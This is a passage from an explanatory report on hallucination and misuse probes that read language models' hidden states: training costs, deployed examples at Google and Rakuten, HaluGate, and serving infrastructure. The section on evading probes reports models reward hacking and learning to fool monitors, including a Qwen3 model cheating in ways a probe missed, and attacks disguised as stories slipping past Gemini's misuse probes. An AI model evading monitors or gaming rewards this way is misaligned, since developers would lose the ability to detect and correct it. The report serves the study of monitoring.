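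The $3,818 does not include the cost of the labels for the probes. Gemini checked five million entities twice, in batches of ten, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same search fee, this would cost around $58,000. Counting the labels, a first training run with probes would be five or six times cheaper than one with Gemini. The savings grow if the developer reuses the probes in later runs, as long as they still work on the new model.

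The probes also graded corrections better than the model itself did. When the probes were used to choose among 256 candidate corrections by the original Gemma, the chosen corrections resolved about 34% of the flagged errors, compared with about 22% when Gemma graded the same candidates in writing. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more.

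Reinforcement learning also reduced hallucinations more than training Gemma to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions. With the same detection probes and inserted corrections, the reduction was 57% after reinforcement learning, 39% after imitation training and 31% for the original Gemma. The imitation result comes from a single run.

### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

If a model is rewarded for getting a good score from a probe, it may learn to get that score without becoming more accurate. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, applies this objection to Goodfire, arguing that a tool for reading a model's internals eventually stops working if developers train the model against it. The developers would then lose a detector, and fewer alarms would make the model look more truthful than it is.

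A model can evade a probe by changing its hidden states so that the same false text no longer triggers an alarm, or by writing the kinds of false text that the probe already misses.

To keep the model from raising its reward by changing its own hidden states, Goodfire runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, and the probes use the copy's hidden states, so the model can affect its reward only by changing its text.

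The frozen copy does not prevent the second kind of evasion, since misleading text would fool the probes on any copy. Prasad and colleagues therefore gave no reward to unreadable or vague corrections and penalised the model for moving too far from its original token probabilities. Their best evidence against evasion is that Gemini's independent grades also improved, which would not have happened if the model had only learned to fool the probes. With one candidate per alarm and no text inserted, the share of flagged errors that Gemma resolved rose from about 17% to 52% during training. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the trained model or the frozen copy, so training had not made the model's hidden states unreadable to them.

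*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows what can happen without a frozen copy. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model and penalised outputs that a probe flagged as bad from that model's own hidden states. In the main test, on coding tasks, the model first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and later its hidden states shifted too. When the researchers discarded flagged outputs instead of penalising them, the hidden states stopped shifting, but the model still cheated in ways the probe missed.

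Wong and colleagues also had the model write biographies, with a reward it could raise by adding many invented facts. The probe had a recall of 68% on its training data but only about 30% on the hallucinations the model produced during its own training, and penalising the probe's alarms did not reduce hallucination. Evasion may not explain the whole drop in recall, because they had trained the probe on other kinds of text. Their reward also encouraged invention, whereas Goodfire's rewarded only how the model handled flagged claims, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen copy.

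*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) recommends using lie detectors in training only if they catch more than 90% of lies in relevant text. It also recommends keeping the model close to a trusted version and checking for evasion with a detector that isn't used in training. Goodfire kept its model close to a reference version and used Gemini as a separate check, but its detection probes caught only 56% of false entities in live use.

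It is unknown how long the frozen copy would hold up if training continued. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath said that with too much training the model began to write nonsense before it learned to subvert the probes. He advised against using the method on the most advanced models for now, because it could damage the signals that other researchers need to audit them.

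## Whether hallucination probes run in deployed systems

General searches of the web, research papers and news up to December 2026 found no company that has publicly confirmed running a hallucination probe on conversations with real users. The searches did not include a check of system cards, the reports in which AI companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards, so they could have missed a mention there. A company could also run a probe without announcing it, because a probe that only logs its scores changes nothing the user sees. Companies do use probes for other purposes, such as detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and finding personal data in messages.

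### Research demonstrations and products

Most published hallucination probes are research demonstrations. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues judged their probes "insufficient for production deployment" because the probes missed too many invented entities and raised too many false alarms. In live use, Goodfire's later probes still missed almost half of the false entities.

Hallucination probes require too little computation for that to limit their deployment. The probe in *DRIFT* adds less than 0.1% to a model's computation. *DRIFT* also uses the probe in a router, which answers immediately when the probe indicates confidence and sends uncertain questions elsewhere, but this router too is a demonstration, not a deployed system.

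Some of the research comes from companies that sell AI services. Baseten, which runs models for customers, published *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), which describes a linear hallucination detector that uses an observer model. Goodfire comes closer to selling a detector. Its product page, *Large Language Models*, advertises the 58% reduction in hallucinations and invites companies that train models to request access. But the page lists the result under research and names no customer that checks answers with these probes. It mainly offers help with training, which a customer could buy without running a probe on live conversations.

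### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

The best-documented probes in a widely used product are Google's, and they detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They write that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, though those probes may differ from the ones in the paper.

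Google tried probes because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop every attack. Probes also avoid the expense of having a second model of similar size read every prompt, which could double the cost of running the service.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can place a short harmful request among whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens is almost certain to miss it. If each token of a 50-token attack scores +5 and each harmless token scores −1, the average is +2 when the prompt also contains 50 harmless tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack gives an average of −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

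An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes them. If each harmful token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack would make up only 5% of the total weight in the long prompt, and the average would be −0.68.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but it lets a single harmless token trigger a false alarm, and a long prompt contains many such tokens. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so, about 9% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of one odd token, while a harmful sentence still gets a high score.

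The table gives error rates for several designs. Kramár and colleagues chose every probe's threshold using short prompts only.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
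| Highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

In the paper's results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of attacks, although the paper's text describes too many false alarms. Training that probe on long prompts fixed its failure to detect attacks, but at 22 times the training cost, largely because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. The selected design was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts. So was one of about 2,500 designs tried by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best.

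Some hallucination probes could have the same weakness. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe averages the observer's hidden states over the whole response, so one false phrase would affect its score less in a long report than in a short answer. Obeso and colleagues avoid this dilution by taking the highest score within each entity.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the rest to the language model.

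When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, this combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain. In Kramár and colleagues' table, Flash has a lower error (2.0%) than the probe (2.5%) that they say outperforms all the language models they tested.

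A similar combination would be harder to build for hallucinations. A language model can usually recognise a request for malware by reading it, but it can't recognise an invented citation unless it has learned the relevant literature or looks the citation up. The second stage would therefore need a web search. A probe with the accuracy that Obeso and colleagues reported would flag about ten entities in a reply with 60. The system would search for only those ten, so it would not check any false entities that the probe missed.

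Misuse is probably also easier to detect, because a request for an attack differs in subject from most other prompts, while a wrong date looks much like a right one. The selected Gemini probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks, much lower error rates than any hallucination probe achieved on long text. It did worse where harmless and harmful prompts share a subject, flagging 6.7% of legitimate short questions about security. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. Hallucination probes do not face attackers trying to evade them, though a similar problem can arise if developers train a model against them.

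Other AI companies are using or developing probes for similar purposes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a LessWrong post, describes probes as a practical and deployed safeguard. It compares Google's probes with Anthropic's, which screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes that detect when an AI agent cheats at its task to get a high score.

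Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. These tools are meant to catch unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This differs from detecting hallucinations, since a model can get a date wrong without trying to hide anything.

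### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that label each token of a message as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

The probes read the hidden states of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of the model that answers the user. The smaller model runs in parallel and processes the message in chunks of at most 128 tokens. A sparse autoencoder splits the smaller model's hidden states into features, and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses those features to label each token.

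Rakuten could not use real customers' data for training, so it used messages written by language models. When Goodfire tested the probes on real messages in English and Japanese, those that used the autoencoder's features found more of the personal data than those that read the hidden states directly. This surprised Goodfire, because probes that read the hidden states directly had done better in most earlier comparisons. On this task, the best probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the data. The probe cost between one-tenth and one-five-hundredth as much as larger language models with similar accuracy.

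Goodfire reported in 2025 that Rakuten had deployed the probes. Rakuten employees co-wrote the report, so this counts as confirmed use at that time. Whether the probes were still running in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Goodfire fine-tuned a much smaller language model to find personal data in the text. It did as well as the probes when matches had to be exact, and better when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases, but a company already running the parallel model can add more probes at almost no cost, without affecting the existing ones.

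The Rakuten system shows that a company can run probes on an observer model in a real product. It is weaker evidence that hallucination probes would work in one, because personal data is much easier to imitate than hallucinations. A made-up phone number looks like a real one, so a probe for personal data can be trained on synthetic messages. But hallucination probes trained on planted factual errors did much worse on natural errors.

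### HaluGate, a detector that reads only text

Developers can also check answers in a live service without using hidden states. In December 2025, vLLM's post *Token-Level Truth* introduced HaluGate, a detector for use with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. HaluGate finds contextual hallucinations by comparing an answer with data the model received from a tool, such as a database. For example, a tool may report that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889, while the model answers that it was built in 1950.

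HaluGate uses three small text classifiers:

1. The first reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs checking. A poem doesn't, but a question about Einstein's birth date does.
2. The second reads the tool's data, the question and the answer, and marks each token of the answer that the data doesn't support.
3. The third compares each marked passage with the data and labels it as contradicted, unsupported or supported. HaluGate drops the passages labelled as supported.

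The first step takes about 12 milliseconds, and HaluGate stops there if the prompt needs no check or there is no tool data to compare the answer with. When all three steps run, vLLM reports a total delay of 76 milliseconds in a typical case and 162 in a slow one, while writing the answer takes 5 to 30 seconds. These totals are evidently for short documents, because the same post lists about 365 milliseconds for detection with 16,000 tokens of context. HaluGate runs on ordinary processors without a GPU.

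Accuracy is a larger concern than speed. The second classifier on its own misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its alarms are false. The third classifier can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a passage that the second didn't mark, so the whole system must also miss nearly half. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three steps together.

Anyone can install the HaluGate software, but the post names no company that uses it with customers. It also can't replace a probe that detects factual errors. If a model states from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, HaluGate has nothing to compare the claim with and can only label the answer "unverified".

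### Getting hidden states out of a running service

Google could attach a probe to Gemini because it controls the model. A company that pays to use another company's closed model has to probe a separate observer model instead, as Rakuten does to detect personal data. A small observer may not have learned the facts it needs to check.

The software that runs a model can make its hidden states hard to collect, even for a developer with full access. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the problems that came up with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang join tokens from many users' requests into one long list to keep the processors busy, so a developer has to trace each hidden state back to its request. These programs also split long prompts and process the pieces separately. The weights of a model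 this large are split across eight GPUs, so a hidden state read at the wrong moment is incomplete.

Goodfire had to modify SGLang to get around these problems. The modified version collected hidden states at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs, and ten groups of eight could process three billion tokens in about six hours. The compressed data took up 33 terabytes, or about 11 kilobytes per token.

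A live probe would need much less storage, because it can compute its score on the GPU and keep one number per token. But it would also have to work while the model writes. Goodfire's system processed finished text, so Goodfire could leave out support for CUDA graphs, which are pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations that speed up writing. They make it difficult to insert extra steps such as copying out a hidden state. Kramár and colleagues likewise tested their probes only on users' prompts and left the model's replies, which a hallucination probe has to use, to future work.

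Adding probes to a live service can take substantial engineering work. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for adding them to the production version of Gemini.

### Keeping a probe accurate

Each new model needs a new probe. The developer can reuse labelled replies from the old model but has to run them through the new one and choose the layer and threshold again. With a LoRA probe, the developer also has to check again that the adapters haven't made the model's writing worse. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the error slightly on average, much less than changing the probe's design did.

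A company that uses an observer model avoids most of this work, but its old labels may still become less useful over time. If newer models make subtler mistakes in place of the old ones, a probe's training data from older replies will contain few examples of the errors it now has to detect.

New labels cost about $0.70 per long reply, a small expense for a large company. Privacy may be the greater obstacle, because labelling real conversations means sending users' text to another model and a search engine. A company may be unable to do that with medical or legal questions. Public prompts avoid this problem but may differ from what users ask.

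Users' questions also change, and a probe can become less accurate without anyone noticing. Regularly labelling a sample of replies can help catch this. Checking 100 replies a week would cost about $70. If each reply contained 50 entities and 10% were false, the sample would include about 500 errors, enough to notice a large drop in recall. A small drop would be harder to detect because the labelling model also makes mistakes.

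Changes in the form of a conversation can affect a probe as much as changes in its subject. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 8.6% of short ones, even though its training data included both kinds. Goodfire reports that the magnitude of hidden states tends to grow as the text gets longer, which can make a probe less reliable, and that processing Rakuten's messages in short chunks reduced the effect.

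### What to show the user

Even a well-maintained probe gives only a score, and the developer must decide what to do with it. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, yellow highlighting gets stronger as the score rises, and scores below 0.4 are not shown. HaluGate offers the operator four options: attach a warning that other software can read, add a warning to the answer, block the answer, or only record the alarm. The first option lets a company send doubtful answers to a human reviewer without showing users anything.

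If most highlighted claims are correct, readers may learn to ignore the highlighting. They may also assume that someone has checked the claims that aren't highlighted. HaluGate reduces this second risk by labelling factual answers that it had no data to check. A probe can't add such a label reliably, because it also gives low scores to many facts the model has learned wrongly.

A probe also doesn't show why it flagged something. If an answer gives the date as 1950 but the tool's data has 1887–1889, HaluGate can show the reader that conflict, while a probe can only mark "1950" as doubtful and the reader has to look up the right date.
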